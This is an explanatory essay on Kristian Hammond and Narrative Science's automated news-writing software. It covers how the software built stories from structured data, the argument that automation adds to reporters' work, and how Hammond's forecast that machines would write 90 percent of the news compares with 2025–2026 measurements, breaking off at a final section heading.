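# Kristian Hammond on AI, automation and the future of knowledge work

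## Who Hammond is and how the news-writing software worked

Kristian Hammond is a computer scientist at Northwestern University and a co-founder of Narrative Science, a company whose software wrote news stories and business reports from tables of figures. Turning data into ordinary sentences is called natural language generation, and using it to produce news stories that no person writes individually is usually called automated journalism. Hammond has publicly promoted automated journalism since 2010. He has said that it adds to journalists' work and does not replace them, but also that machines would soon write about 90 percent of the news. These claims seem hard to reconcile, though how much they conflict depends partly on what the software could do.

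Hammond studied philosophy at Yale and planned to go to law school until a fellow member of a science-fiction club suggested trying a job as a programmer. Morris (2025), in *Riding the AI Wave*, a profile for Northwestern's magazine, reports that Hammond earned a Yale doctorate in computer science in 1986, had a laboratory at the University of Chicago, and joined Northwestern in 1998, where Hammond now holds the Bill and Cathy Osborn chair. In 2010 Hammond founded Narrative Science with Larry Birnbaum, another Northwestern computer scientist, and Stuart Frankel, a former executive of the advertising firm DoubleClick, who became chief executive. The business software company Salesforce bought Narrative Science in 2021 and built its technology into Tableau, a program for analysing and charting data. In 2022 Hammond launched Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence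 (CASMI), which funds research on the harm AI can do. Hammond now also worries about people losing the habit of reasoning for themselves.

### From box score to story

In the spring of 2009, journalism and computer science students in a Northwestern class wrote a program that produced baseball reports from game records. It was soon named StatsMonkey. Rich Gordon, who led the class with Hammond, Birnbaum and a fourth professor, defended the program in *Machine-Generated News a Threat to Journalists?* (Gordon, 2009). Narrative Science licensed it from the university, and by the autumn of 2010 the company's software was writing previews, quarter-by-quarter updates and match reports for two big college football conferences.

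That October, Hammond explained the method in an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Paskin's *The Future of Journalism?* (2010). Much of the detail missing from the interview is in a patent, *System and method for using data and angles* (2013), whose inventors were Birnbaum, Hammond and two students on the project.

In an invented college baseball game, Harmon, the visitors, score three runs in the second inning when a batter doubles with the bases loaded. Lakeside score once in the seventh and trail 3–1 with one out in the bottom of the ninth, the last half-inning. A single and a walk then put two runners on base, and Ortiz, the Lakeside shortstop, hits a home run to win the game 4–3.

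The software started with the box score, a table of what each player and team did, and the play-by-play, a log of every play in order. Both are structured data, meaning facts held in fixed fields. The play-by-play looks like prose, but scorers write it in such a small, fixed vocabulary that Birnbaum and colleagues treat it as equivalent to numbers. Hammond told Paskin that a reporter who hadn't been at a game would use the same data to write it up. The software also used past statistics, so the story could mention that a player was close to a record.

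Next the software marked the plays that mattered. Hammond said a play counted if it changed the score, changed who was winning, or set up a play that did. In the invented game, Harmon's double changes both the score and the lead, while Lakeside's run in the seventh changes only the score. The single and the walk in the ninth change neither, but they count because they set up the home run. The patent adds a finer measure, win probability, which uses past games to estimate each team's chance of winning from a given position. The software used the change in that figure from one play to the next. Lakeside's chance might go from 20 percent to 100 on the home run, but rise by only five points on the run in the seventh. Another statistic, the leverage index, measures how much a play could have changed the game, so it picks up missed chances. If Lakeside had left the bases loaded in the eighth, the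 software would probably have written a sentence about it.

The software then chose an "angle", Hammond's word for the kind of story the game made, such as a rout, a surprise win or a back-and-forth contest. In the patent, an angle is a pattern with conditions for when it applies and an importance score on a scale of, say, one to ten. It contains no text. "Rout" fails for Lakeside against Harmon because the margin was one run. "Come-from-behind victory" passes, as do "walk-off win" (the home team wins on the final play) and "heroic individual performance", since Ortiz drove in three of the four runs. If the comeback has the highest importance score, it leads the story. The software could drop an angle whose facts all belonged to a more important one, so it can drop the walk-off, which rests entirely on a home run that the comeback already uses. It can combine the heroic performance with the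 comeback in a compound angle. The plays that made an angle apply also became the facts that the story reported under it, so the choice of angle settled most of the content.

Some facts had to appear whatever the angle. Hammond called these "compulsories". In the interview's example, a baseball story must mention the pitching. Lakeside's starting pitcher, Reed, allowed three runs in six innings and struck out seven. The comeback can be described without him, so the line about his pitching goes near the end.

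The last step was choosing the wording and tone. Narrative Science employed writers who knew what sports readers were used to, including a freelance reporter who covered high school games for the *Chicago Tribune*. The software could phrase the same angle differently for different readers, describing a game as a comeback for one team's fans and a heartbreaking defeat for the other's. The Big Ten Network, a college sports channel, asked for something nice about a Big Ten team even when it lost to a team from outside the conference. The margin that counted as a blowout had to differ between high school and professional football, partly to spare teenagers embarrassment.

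Lakeside's readers might then get this: "Ortiz hit a three-run home run in the bottom of the ninth inning to give Lakeside a 4–3 win over Harmon. Lakeside had trailed since the second. Reed struck out seven and allowed three runs in six innings." Harmon's version might open: "Harmon came within two outs of victory before a ninth-inning home run turned a 3–1 lead into a 4–3 loss."

All this took seconds. When the product launched, Frankel told *BusinessWeek* that it had "no human author and no human editing", a remark repeated in Northwestern Engineering's *McCormick Start-Up Featured in BusinessWeek*. But Hammond told Paskin that people read every story when a new sport or format began, and stopped once they had dealt with the glitches. Even then, the stories depended on a good deal of earlier human work, because people had chosen the angles, set the thresholds and written the phrases once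 for thousands of games.

NPR's 2011 piece *‘Robot Journalist’ Out-Writes Human Sports Reporter* includes an example of the software's writing. A University of Virginia pitcher had thrown a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base, but the losing university's sports site didn't mention this until the second-to-last paragraph of its story. A person had written that story, though writers at the sports site Deadspin assumed a machine had. Narrative Science ran the game's figures through its own system, which produced a story that opened with the perfect game, then gave the losing pitcher's line and the inning in which Virginia went ahead for good. Deadspin conceded that the machine's version was better. This is a weak test of quality, since the company picked the game after the fact and a perfect game is about the easiest thing to find in a box score. It does show how the method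 worked in a real story, with the angle first, then the compulsory pitching line and the play that changed the lead.

### What the software could not see

The main limit follows from the first step. *New reporter?* (Lever, 2012) quotes Hammond telling the news agency AFP, "If it's not in the data, we can't say anything about it." Lever gives the examples of an injury or the weather affecting a game. Gordon's example comes from the Chicago Cubs' 2003 playoffs, when a spectator got to a foul ball before a fielder who might have caught it for an out. If Reed left the mound after six innings with a sore elbow, the Lakeside story would mention the six innings but not the elbow. The patent describes a way to search the web for quotations and background to go with a story, which loosens the limit a little, but someone must still have asked the question and published the answer.

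The software also depended on someone keeping score, and it could write nothing without those records. For the Big Ten Network's stories, scorekeepers at the universities e-mailed in the data, according to Nieman Reports. Where such records existed, the software could work on a scale that no newsroom could match. Hammond told Lever that it had covered 370,000 Little League games in a year.

Narrative Science's software settled every fact before it produced any wording, whereas a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces facts and wording together. It learns patterns from a very large body of text and builds its answer piece by piece from what is likely to come next. In *The Hallucination Problem*, an essay for the safety centre CASMI, Hammond explains that this design leads to fluent falsehoods because the output is reliable only where the likely words are also the true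 ones. At a 2023 panel reported in Northwestern Engineering's *Fluency vs. Fact* (2023), Hammond called such models "more fluency engines than information systems". That judgement fits a model answering from its training alone, and by 2025 Hammond was telling Morris that chatbots had greatly improved because they now looked things up. The two kinds of software also differ in what they can write about, and that difference is more lasting. Given a correct box score, the older software would not be expected to report a home run that never happened, but it could report a council meeting only if someone had first turned the meeting into a table. A language model can write about either the game or the meeting without such a table. Any reassurance about jobs that rests on what the older software could not write about therefore does not apply to language models.

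The two designs can also work together. In *SATYRN* (Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Hammond's group, a program computed facts from a database and a language model put them into words. Over 86 percent of the claims in the resulting reports were accurate, against 57 percent for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could run its own calculations. Those models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. Still, up to one claim in seven was wrong even with the facts supplied, so the combination wrote better prose than the older software but was less reliable.

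### Augmentation, replacement and who was selling

Augmentation means using a machine so that a worker can do more or better work while staying in the job. Replacement means using a machine to do work that a person was paid for, so that fewer people have jobs doing it. The same machine can augment one worker and replace another. Suppose Lakeside's local paper buys the software. The software augments the staff reporter, who no longer has to type up the game as it ends and can go down to the locker room for interviews, a use that Gordon proposed in 2009. It also replaces the freelancer whom the paper used to pay to sit through the midweek games and file four paragraphs on each. A report on a Little League game that nobody would have paid to cover is neither augmentation nor replacement, at least until someone uses it in their work.

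Hammond used the same pair of words early on, telling Nieman Reports that the company wanted "to augment what is out there rather than to replace" existing work. He was describing coverage, so the software could add to a newspaper's sports pages as a whole and still replace the freelance writer.

Hammond was selling the software when making most of these early statements. In 2012 Hammond was on leave from the university to work as the company's chief technology officer, and was still on leave in October 2014. Publishers considering the software would have been glad to hear that it could do much of the writing without causing a fight with the newsroom. Hammond suggested to Paskin that it would end up creating jobs, and made the 90 percent forecast a year later. In a post about its coverage in the *New York Times*, Narrative Science (2011) also publicised Hammond's prediction that a program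 would win a Pulitzer Prize within five years, along with the remark "I'll be damned if it's not our technology". Hammond's commercial interest does not make these claims false, but it does make Hammond's word poor evidence for the forecasts and assurances. Hammond's word is better evidence for the method, because the patent describes it in enough detail for other engineers to judge.

News soon stopped being the company's main business. Frankel told Mitra (2015), in *Building a Cool Technology Company from Chicago*, that the company formally moved from media content to business software at the beginning of 2013. A spokesperson gave Digiday a similar account in *Reality check* and named finance, marketing, advertising, insurance and government as the new markets. By then the product was Quill, a program that wrote stories and reports from any sort of structured data. It had about 50 customers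 when Hammond described it in BigDATAwire's *Your Big Data Will Read To You Now* (2014). One was the bank Credit Suisse, whose clients had been getting screens of charts so complex that even the developers behind the analysis did not know how to use them. Quill used the same data to write the clients an account of how a company was doing.

The baseball method carried over easily to business. Birnbaum and colleagues had already given business examples in the patent. A firm that moves from loss to profit is news in roughly the way a change of lead is, and profits far from the analysts' median forecast are a kind of upset. By early 2015 financial services brought in about half of the revenue, and Frankel said the company still did "a little bit in media". Other customers included US intelligence agencies, a medical billing firm and advertising agencies. Frankel said account managers at the advertising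 agencies spent much of their time analysing campaign data and preparing client reports, and Quill could do that for them.

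## The argument that automated stories add to reporters' work

In 2010 *Bloomberg Businessweek* covered Narrative Science under the headline "Are Sportswriters Really Necessary?" Hammond told Nieman Reports that the company meant to augment coverage, not replace "what is already being done". Between 2010 and 2013 he gave journalists three reasons to believe this.

One reason was that the software wrote stories nobody was writing. In 2010, Nieman Reports gave the example of Little League games that a local paper could not afford to cover. Hammond described the software in American Journalism Review's *Robot Writers and the Digital Age* (2013) as "writing stories in spaces where no one is writing stories". Another reason, which Hammond gave Paskin in October 2010, was that cheap local stories would earn newspapers money to spend on hiring. The last reason, from the 2013 article, was that machines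 and people are good at different things.

If nobody was writing the stories, no reporter loses work when a machine starts writing them. The claim about money is stronger because, if true, it means there will also be new jobs. The claim about different strengths would explain why reporters' jobs should stay safe as the software improves.

### Stories nobody was writing

Youth sport is Hammond's best example. Volunteers scored youth games in an app made by the company GameChanger, and from March 2011 Narrative Science's software turned their data into recaps. Hammond told American Journalism Review that the software had written about three million of these stories in the previous year. GameChanger's founder, Ted Sullivan, said tens of thousands of such games took place every week without a reporter. In an NPR interview carried in WFAE's *Robot Reporters*, Hammond guessed that a Little League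 story might have ten readers, all of them children. No newspaper would pay someone to write for so few readers, so the software wasn't taking a reporter's job.

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, used Quill in a similar way in 2013. Its journalists spent months checking a government data set on American schools, and the software then wrote a short profile of each of the 52,000 schools. College sport fits the claim less well. According to Nieman Reports, Northwestern's student newspaper covered about 25 percent of the season's baseball games. Software that wrote up every game would cover the ones the paper missed, but it would also compete with the student reporters on the games they covered.

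A larger test began in July 2014, when the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, started automating its stories on companies' quarterly earnings. It used Wordsmith, a program from Narrative Science's competitor Automated Insights. Like Quill, Wordsmith worked from structured data and rules that people had written in advance. By the AP's account, its reporters had been writing about 300 earnings stories a quarter. The automated total passed 3,000 a quarter by January 2015, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016), and 4,000 by the end of that year, according to Nieman Lab (2016). Nieman Lab also described a study in which Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu found that 57 percent of the companies had received no AP coverage before automation.

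So most of the output was new. But AP also gave the software the 300 or so stories that its reporters had been writing, and in that respect it did replace "what is already being done". Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge, told Poynter (2014) that the change would affect "several dozen reporters" and that he wanted them reporting instead of processing data. Staff kept working on stories about the larger companies. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* explains that they always added their own reporting on 80 companies, and that editors reviewed the stories on another 220 and sometimes added to them. The total of 300 is about the number of stories that reporters had written by hand.

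AP cut no jobs as a result, according to a Poynter article (2015) based on a press release from Automated Insights. Sources differ on how much time reporters gained. Nieman Reports gives Ferrara's estimate as 20 percent of staff time across the whole business desk, while the Columbia Journalism Review guide gives it as 20 percent of the time that had gone into earnings stories, which would be much less. Lisa Gibbs, the desk's editor, said the time went into longer pieces that the desk had previously struggled to fit in. One reporter, for instance, travelled to stem cell clinics for a story on how little oversight they received.

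This is augmentation, and it is good evidence for Hammond's argument. But the evidence on time and jobs comes from AP's own managers and its supplier, and it covers only about the first eighteen months.

Some of these stories had gone unwritten only since the cutbacks of the 2000s when, according to Nieman Reports, many smaller companies dropped out of AP's coverage. Hammond told Paskin that publishers "simply didn't have the manpower anymore". A *Guardian* writer remarked more harshly in 2015 that automated stories could already replace work that wire reporters once did. Apparently nobody on AP's desk lost a job to the software, but earlier job cuts had left some of the gap it filled. An editor who can fill such a gap cheaply has less reason to hire anyone back.

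### Whether cheap stories paid for new reporters

Paskin asked Hammond whether the software could put people out of work. Hammond replied that local newspapers were "fighting for survival". He said a paper could use cheap local stories to fill two more pages, sell advertisements on them, and use the extra money to hire someone "to write the stories we can't touch".

Some evidence supports the early steps of the argument. *Forbes* began publishing Narrative Science's earnings previews on its website in 2012, and the Columbia Journalism Review guide reports that the magazine's audience broadened and its traffic and advertising revenue rose. The guide does not mention any reporters hired with the money. AP didn't expect extra revenue from local markets. Ferrara told Nieman Reports that the agency saw the automated stories as a way to keep customers, particularly newspapers that had lost staff.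 GameChanger found people willing to pay for youth sports stories, which it included in a premium service at $7.99 a month. But the subscription money went to GameChanger, which held the data, and a local newspaper hoping to sell advertisements beside the same kind of story would have gained nothing from it.

Automation did create a few jobs. AP hired an automation editor to find more work for software to do. The *Miami Herald* added a bot to its real estate coverage in 2021 and in 2025 hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" to oversee machine-written material. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that, according to an employee at the paper in July 2026, this person was by then simply reporting on real estate. That is roughly the kind of hire Hammond had in mind, but it is one job, and the account doesn't suggest that savings from automation paid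 for it.

The weakest step is probably the advertising. *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026) describes two decades of contraction in American newspapers, which began with the rise of the internet and the loss of classified advertising and continued as social media split up the audience. Two more pages of local sport would not have brought back many of the lost advertisers or readers. A publisher losing money may also need any savings just to cover its losses. In a recording of a November 2026 staff meeting, reported in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026), Jeff Dorsey, chief operating officer of the newspaper chain McClatchy, said its AI plan would "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". Hammond's plan for new hiring was reasonable in 2010, but the evidence since then does not support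 it.

### What machines and people do well

In 2013 Hammond told American Journalism Review that machines are good at some things and people at others, and that the software was meant to combine the strengths of both. AP's experience fits this quite closely. Ferrara said automation cut the share of earnings stories with errors from about seven percent to about one percent, mostly by removing typos and transposed digits.

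A mistake in July 2015 illustrates the other half of the claim. Netflix had just split each of its shares into seven, but the data sent to AP's software did not reflect the split. The share price had roughly doubled since January, so each new share was worth about two-sevenths of an old share's January price, and the software reported a fall of 71 percent. A business reporter would almost certainly have checked such a figure, but AP published most of the stories without an editor reading them.

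But this difference protects only people who mainly do work that machines do badly. The Columbia Journalism Review guide predicted that automation would replace journalists who only covered routine topics, while creating some jobs in building the software. Matt McFarland, a high school sports editor at the *Washington Post*, also expected it to replace some jobs, in the same article where Hammond argued for combining reporters and machines. Dividing the work between them also doesn't determine how many people a publisher will pay to do the human part.

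The division of work between reporters and computers has also shifted. McFarland doubted in 2013 that anyone could teach a computer sarcasm or irony, but language models now write both. Reporters are left mostly with finding things out, for example by going to a meeting or persuading someone to talk. That is a large part of journalism, but it's a narrower defence than Hammond offered in 2013, when people still wrote better than computers.

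### Newsroom jobs since language models

Since language models don't need structured data, they can write many of the stories that reporters were already writing. McClatchy, for example, introduced a tool called the "Content Scaling Agent" in 2026. Mills Rodrigo reports that the chain has mainly used it to produce summarised versions of articles its staff have already written. Reporters in unionised newsrooms refused to let their names appear on the results, and several unions filed grievances because the company had not given the notice their contracts required.

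The claim that machines write only what nobody else writes no longer holds. Some publishers still use language models to extend coverage. News engineers interviewed for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) described using them for weather summaries and automated newsletters. But one of the engineers also said that their organisation had dismissed some proofreaders after building its own tool similar to ChatGPT. This is a case of software replacing workers, although the account comes from one person and gives no numbers.

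The broadest evidence on hiring is more reassuring, but it is early. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared job advertisements for editorial and other roles at 30 newspaper publishers before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Editorial advertisements fell more slowly than the rest, and their share of all advertisements did not drop. They should have fallen faster if publishers had been using AI to replace writers and editors. Zhao and Berman also found no sign on the publishers' web pages that they had used the technology to publish more articles.

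This is evidence against an early wave of replacement, but not against job losses in general. Job advertisements reflect plans to hire, so the data don't include layoffs, and a publisher that cut every department equally would look unchanged. The publishers studied also had large audiences, unlike most small local papers. The authors note that their study period came before the wide adoption of AI in search.

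Djordje Padejski of Arizona State University's Knight Center examined 160 AI projects that news organisations built between 2022 and 2025. Editor and Publisher's *After 3 years of AI in newsrooms, what has changed?* (2026) summarises the result as an industry focused more on efficiency than on transformation. This does not settle whether AI adds to reporters' work or replaces it, because efficiency can mean that each reporter does more or that a newsroom has fewer reporters.

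By late 2026 some publishers were openly linking job cuts to AI. Brooker (2026) reported in *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs as it targets being 'global, AI-powered'* that the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, announced up to 100 job cuts in October and cited its ambition to become a "global, AI-powered" business. That ambition does not prove that software will do the work of the people who leave. Other cuts have ordinary explanations. Katz (2026) reported in *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India* that AP, which had said that automating earnings stories eliminated no jobs, planned in November to cut eight photo editing jobs in the United States and move the work to India.

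McClatchy is the hardest case to sort out. In September 2026 it laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and media workers at 17 publications, about 30 percent of its staff in the NewsGuild union. The *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters. The company and people close to it have given several explanations:

- An unnamed person close to the decision told the *New York Times* that the layoffs were not about AI and reflected business performance.
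- An internal memo that Noveck quotes explained that McClatchy had kept up its spending on local reporters for five years, and that subscriber interest did not justify it.
- The company told the Idaho union that inability to pay wages was not the reason.
- Two months after the layoffs, executives presented a plan to automate "non-core as well as core functions" and spoke of needing cash to stay afloat.

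These explanations are hard to reconcile, but the jobs that were cut offer some evidence. The reporters covering city hall in Miami and Tacoma were among those who lost their jobs, and the union said Tacoma would have no dedicated reporter on city hall, county government or local schools. Machines did not take over these reporters' work, and could not have done it. Meanwhile, McClatchy was launching lifestyle websites that carried AI-generated articles on subjects such as true crime and college sport. This looks more like a shift of money away from local reporting than direct replacement of reporters, with AI making the new business cheaper to run.

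AI may also have contributed to the losses behind such decisions. McClatchy's executives told staff that paid digital subscribers had fallen by 17 percent in a year and unique visitors by 39 percent. Zhao and Berman found that visits to news sites from search engines were stable until May 2024, when Google began placing AI-written summaries in its search results, and then declined. Google also changed its ranking system that August, so the summaries may not account for the whole decline. Keierleber lists changing reader habits and heavy debt among McClatchy's other problems. But if readers take the answer from a summary and never visit the newspaper, reporters can lose their jobs because of AI even when it writes none of their stories. Hammond's three reasons don't address this possibility, because they all concern who does the writing.

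## The forecast that machines would write 90 percent of the news

In December 2011, about a year after telling Nieman Reports that Narrative Science wanted to augment news coverage, Hammond had a new blog post titled "Why 90% of news will be computer generated in 15 years". That title is the clearest record of the forecast in his own words. Most people who later repeated the forecast paraphrased it, and many changed the deadline.

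A journalism blogger summarised Hammond's argument in *News generated by computers* (2011). Hammond expected businesses, governments and sports organisations to produce more and more data, and computers to get better at turning ordinary text into data. With some human guidance, software could combine data from both sources into richer stories. Hammond also argued that news organisations increasingly had to earn their money from many small audiences, and could not afford to have people write everything for each of them. Computers could write local crime reports, reports on a reader's own share portfolio, and youth sports stories on a scale that was "previously impossible". On this argument, most of the 90 percent would be stories that no one was yet writing.

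### Versions of the forecast

Hammond repeated the figure in 2012 to Steven Levy, who was profiling the company for *Wired*. According to InPublishing, Hammond said "when pressed" that computers would write more than 90 percent of all news within fifteen years. He had already put the number in the title of a blog post, so he seems to have been less reluctant than "when pressed" suggests.

Other accounts gave different dates or none. Digiday reported that Hammond had said in 2011 that machines would "soon" write 90 percent of the news. Versions with a date appeared in the *Guardian*, on the personal blog SocraticGadfly (2015), in The Next Web's *The pen is not mightier than the robot* (2016), and in a book chapter by the researcher Noam Latar, listed by Meta-Guide. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, attributed a version with a date to the company.

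| Account | Date of the account or statement | What it attributes to Hammond or the company | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's blog post | December 2011 | 90% of news in 15 years (Hammond's own title) | December 2026 |
| Digiday | Statement made in 2011 | Over 90%, "soon" (paraphrase) | None |
| InPublishing, on the *Wired* profile | 2012 | More than 90% within 15 years (paraphrase) | 2027 |
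| Latar, listed by Meta-Guide | 2015 | 90% within 5–10 years (paraphrase) | 2020–2025 |
| SocraticGadfly | March 2015 | 90% "could be" automated (paraphrase) | Mid-2020s |
| The *Guardian* | June 2015 | 90% by 2030 | 2030 |
| The Next Web | September 2016 | Over 90% in 15 years (paraphrase) | 2031 |
| Knowledge at Wharton | About 2019 | 90% by 2025, credited to the company (paraphrase) | 2025 |

Some of these deadlines probably come from careless repetition. "Soon" looks like the 2011 forecast without the fifteen years. The Next Web's writer had been reading Martin Ford's book *The Rise of the Robots* and may have copied "in 15 years" from an older account without adjusting the date. The *Guardian*'s 2030 is fifteen years after its article, so Hammond may have renewed the forecast, or the newspaper may have counted from 2015. December 2026 is the fairest deadline because it follows from Hammond's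 own post, though 2030 is a more generous alternative.

The wording of the forecast also varies. Big Think's *In 15 Years, Machines Will Do 90% of Journalism* turned a forecast about writing into one about journalism, which also includes interviewing people and finding documents. Twipe's *Will robots soon replace human reporting?* (2017) attributed a quotation about "newsbots" to Hammond without giving a source, so it is poor evidence of what he said.

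The Pulitzer forecast is better documented. In September 2011 the *New York Times* reported that someone in the media had predicted a computer program would win a Pulitzer Prize within 20 years. Hammond disagreed, and Northwestern Engineering's *Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science Featured in New York Times* quotes the reply: "In five years, a computer program will win a Pulitzer Prize". By February 2016, seven months before that deadline, Hammond was calling the prize a worthy "if more distant" goal, according to a *New York Times* paraphrase reprinted in Northwestern Engineering's *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science*. That April, a *Guardian* article that appears in The Baron's *AI is already making inroads into journalism* quoted Hammond as predicting that a machine would win "one day".

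### The machine-written share and reporters' jobs

At first sight, a forecast that machines will write 90 percent of the news contradicts an assurance that they will not replace reporters. To see whether it does, it helps to write out the machine-written share, which is the number of stories written by machines divided by the number of all stories published:

machine-written share = M / (M + H)

The share of news stories written by machines can rise because machines write more or because people write fewer.

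The 2010 Nieman Reports article on Hammond's plans gives figures that illustrate the first case. Journalists covered only about 350 of some 6,000 publicly traded American companies, and Hammond thought computers could cover many more. If reporters kept writing one story about each of the 350, and software wrote one about each of the other 5,650, machines would write 94 percent of the stories without any reporter losing work. This example is hypothetical, but it shows that the forecast and the assurance can both be true.

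The same figures can also describe a heavy loss of work for reporters. Suppose publishers never extend their coverage beyond the 350 companies, and hand 315 of them to software. Reporters then write 35 stories instead of 350. The machine-written share is 315 / 350, or 90 percent, and nine-tenths of the reporters' work on company news has gone. This is the easier way to reach Hammond's number, because if all 350 human stories continue, software has to write 3,150 new ones, ten times as many as in the second case. So we can't infer the effect on employment from the forecast alone. Even H is only a count of stories, and a newsroom could keep its whole staff while publishing fewer, longer pieces.

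The Associated Press's earnings stories came close to the harmless version of the forecast. Software alone wrote about 3,700 of the 4,000, or 92.5 percent, even counting the 300 or so that staff still checked or added to as human work. AP reported no job cuts. Hammond's 90 percent therefore came true on one beat within about four years. But earnings reports suited the software unusually well, because every company publishes the same kinds of figures every quarter.

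The order of events also counts in Hammond's favour, because he spoke of augmentation in 2010 and made the forecast in 2011. He therefore did not come up with the reassurance to calm journalists whom the forecast had frightened. In 2012 he gave Levy the forecast and the reassurance together. *What percentage of news would be written by computers in 15 years?* (Blackman, 2012) quotes Levy's account, in which Hammond insisted that the remaining reporters would keep their jobs because computers would cover events that no journalist was covering.

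This reading holds only if people weren't already writing these stories, and some of Hammond's own examples may not meet that condition. Wes Wolfe, a reader six years out of college, replied to *News generated by computers* that the only newspaper jobs that offered interviews involved local crime reports and high school and youth sports. Wolfe expected that career path to disappear if software cost less than $25,000 a year. This is one person's experience, but software that can cover the games a small paper misses can also cover the games the paper pays beginners to write about.

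### Prizes and long features

The arithmetic is no defense of the Pulitzer forecast. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Plan of Award* (2026) provides for 15 journalism awards a year, in categories such as investigative reporting, local reporting and criticism. Because the number is fixed, a program that won an award would take it from people, for work that newspapers already pay people to do. Hammond could answer that the program might win for a story no reporter would have found. "We can tell the stories hidden in data," he told the *Guardian* in 2016. That is possible, and the first winning story would then be an addition to journalism. But a publisher with a program good enough to win a Pulitzer would have little reason to use it only where it had no reporters.

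Hammond also suggested to the *Guardian* in 2015 that software would write long features. By May 2012, Narrative Science was looking to expand eventually into long-form news, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Could a Computer Write This Story?* Magazines and newspapers already had staff and freelance writers for features. On these two points Hammond was forecasting that machines would do reporters' existing work. That fits Hammond's expectation that machines will surpass people better than it fits the promise of augmentation.

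### Counting readers instead of stories

Digiday disputed the forecast on different grounds, under the headline "robots will not be writing the news". It found the automated earnings previews on *Forbes*'s website tedious to read. The latest, on the video game retailer GameStop, had 62 views a day after publication, while another recent story about GameStop had more than 20,000. Matt Waite, a journalism professor at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, told Digiday that the excitement came from "startup-company brashness" and journalists' anxiety.

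If those two stories were all the news, machines would have written 50 percent of it by number of stories and about 0.3 percent by number of views. In the illustration with 6,000 companies, if each of the 5,650 automated stories got 62 views and each of the 350 human ones got 20,000, the automated stories would make up 94 percent of the stories published but just under 5 percent of the views.

One pair of stories is weak evidence, and the comparison is unfair if the popular one had been online longer or covered bigger news. But Digiday reported that the other automated stories performed just as badly. Hammond could reasonably have replied that the software was meant for stories with very few readers. Digiday's figures don't refute a forecast about the number of stories, but they do show why the number sounded more important than it was, since most people who hear that machines will write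 90 percent of the news probably imagine 90 percent of the news they read.

The definition of a news story matters even more, because a looser one would make the forecast come true sooner. Automated Insights, AP's supplier, told InformationWeek in 2014 (*Big Data Learns To Write*) that it had published more than 300 million stories for clients in the previous year, in fields that included fantasy football and personal fitness. If each of those was a news story, people would have had to write over 33 million stories that year to keep the machine-written share below 90 percent. Few editors would call a summary of one person's fantasy football week news, but Hammond's forecast did include personalised reports on share portfolios.

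It is also unclear how much a machine must do before a story counts as machine-written. At RADAR, a British agency that automates local news, a data journalist reports the background and writes a template, and software fills in the figures for each area. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one journalist could produce about 200 regional stories a week from each template. Bloomberg said that automation "touches" 30 percent of its content, which could mean anything from writing a whole story to transcribing an interview.

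### Machine-written news in 2025 and 2026

The best measurement for American newspapers is by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9 percent as mixed, meaning it classified some passages as human-written and others as AI-generated. The total, about 9 percent, is roughly a tenth of Hammond's figure.

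Very few of those labels are likely to be false alarms. Pangram's makers say it wrongly flags 0.001 percent of human-written news articles, and an outside study found 0.08 percent. Two of the detector's developers co-wrote the paper, so it helps that the team also tested it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when almost no newspaper writer could have been using a chatbot. Pangram flagged 5 of them. At that rate of 0.1 percent, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 articles, far fewer than the 17,059 it flagged.

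The detector is more likely to miss machine writing. The team ran 1,000 of the articles through a competing detector, GPTZero, which gave the same label to 98.4 percent of the articles Pangram had labeled human but only 78.4 percent of those it had labeled AI, perhaps because the two treat mixed text differently. Pangram may also miss stories from older programs such as Quill, which used phrases people wrote in advance. The sample left out print-only papers and most sites without a working news feed. Even if Pangram had missed half of the machine-written articles, the machine-written share would still be under a fifth.

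The rates vary widely by subject and publisher. Weather had the highest rate of any subject, at 27.7 percent, as Hammond's argument about data would suggest. At papers owned by Advance Publications, Pangram flagged 81 percent of weather articles, so here too one kind of news at one publisher has come close to the forecast. But the rate was also 16.1 percent for science and technology and 11.7 percent for health, subjects that rarely come as a table of figures. Language models can write about them without one, so part of the growth Hammond predicted has come from a different technology from the one he was selling.

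Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 had a share of 1.7 percent, compared with 9.3 percent at smaller ones. The circulation figures are mostly from 2019, but they suggest that the share would be lower still if weighted by readers. Russell and colleagues also checked by hand 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They found invented or wrong claims in 41 percent of the AI-generated articles and 5 percent of the human ones. AP's automated earnings stories, by contrast, had fewer errors than the ones its reporters used to write.

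The share has probably risen since. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) includes a test of detectors on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, of which a newer version of Pangram labelled 188 as AI. That 18.8 percent is far below 90 percent, though it is only a rough indication, because the test was meant to compare detectors and the mix of publications may differ from the 2025 sample.

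Estimates for the whole web vary widely. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reports that one in ten of 10,000 random pages the Pew Research Center examined from July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote or helped to write about 35 percent of new English-language pages by mid-2025, and an estimate from the firm Graphite that nearly half of a random sample of English pages were mainly AI-generated. Estimates are higher for new pages than for a sample that includes many pages from before ChatGPT. None of these figures reaches 90 percent, but they are a weak guide to Hammond's forecast because most web pages are not news.

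### Which deadlines have passed

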